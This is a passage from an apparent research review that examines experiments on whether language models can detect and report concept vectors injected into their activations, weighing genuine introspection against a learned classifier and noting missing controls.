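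This design avoids a weakness that Singh and colleagues found in other tests with solved examples, where a model could work out the labels from the text. Here the messages look the same whatever the injection, so the answers must depend on the altered activations. But a model could answer correctly without knowing that the labels describe its own state. Its attention heads could compare the latest message with the earlier ones and copy the label of the closest match. This would work equally well if the labels were "red", "green" and "blue".

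In a harder task, the models had to add two numbers, and double the sum if they detected a particular injected emotion, such as anger. Injections of other concepts were not supposed to change the answer. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B did best. In a similar task, the models had to summarise an amendment to the US constitution, or the next amendment if they detected the emotion. Only Gemma stayed clearly above the baseline, and it did so even without examples.

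These two tasks rule out the idea that the vector directly produces the answer, since a vector for "anger" has no obvious connection with doubling a sum. They also show a model using the injected state to choose what to do. But the model may still treat the anger as a property of the message and not of itself. Models routinely classify the emotional tone of messages, and an injection at a message's tokens could make the message seem angry.

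### An old ability or a new classifier

These models may have been able to detect injections before training, in which case training only taught them to report it. Or training may have created a classifier for a certain kind of vector. Singh and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models from their experiments because of this second possibility.

The best evidence for the first reading comes from models without such training. Zou and colleagues found that three such models could locate injections well above chance, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a signal in Qwen 32B that mostly did not show in its answers. The gain from the constant learned vector in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also supports this reading. LoRA is much less restrictive than a constant vector because it adds millions of trainable weights, including in the layers after the injection, and these weights could detect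 the injection themselves.

Among the seven models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained, detection rates before training were hardly related to rates afterwards. Llama 3 8B had the highest rate before training and the lowest after it, while Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 90.8%. If training merely revealed an ability, one might expect the models that detected most before training to detect most afterwards. But this is weak evidence, because an untrained model that always denies having thoughts could still contain a strong signal. Measuring the logits of "yes" and "no" before training would give a fairer comparison.

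Success on new concepts is consistent with both introspection and a learned classifier, since a classifier can also learn what many concept vectors have in common. The failure on vectors made in other ways favours the classifier explanation, though some of those vectors may not represent their concepts well.

A general ability to monitor internal states should also help with other tasks, but the results on those tasks are mostly negative, as they were for Gemma 27B with its learned vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether trained models could resist an injection that pushed them towards a targeted wrong answer. All five models gave the targeted answer more often after training than before, and Gemma 2 9B's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase arises because untrained models often produce garbled text under strong injections, which doesn't count as the targeted answer.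 Nobody had trained the models to resist, but they might have resisted somewhat better if they had gained a usable sense of interference.

The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Weakening the LoRA correction by a tenth raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. Hahami and colleagues saw much smaller losses, perhaps because their models had to learn to report only a number.

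### No test with odd prompts alone

None of these studies repeated the control by Singh and colleagues, which uses a strange prompt and no injected vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa came closest by telling Gemma 2 9B that it was an assistant discussing one concept while they injected another. The model named the injected concept in 70% of trials and never named the one in the text. When it failed, it tended to deny any injection, as when the text was about cats and the vector was for "dog". This shows that text can keep the model from detecting an injection, but because every trial included an injection, the test can't show whether text alone would make the model report one.

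The forum study has the same gap. An easy way to fill it would be to send the model an angry message without an injection and see whether it doubles the sum. Singh and colleagues expect that researchers could train models to tell injections from odd prompts. They add that a model could do this by recognising a mark left by the added vector, without monitoring its own states. A more informative experiment would therefore train models only on injections and ordinary controls, and save the odd prompts for testing.
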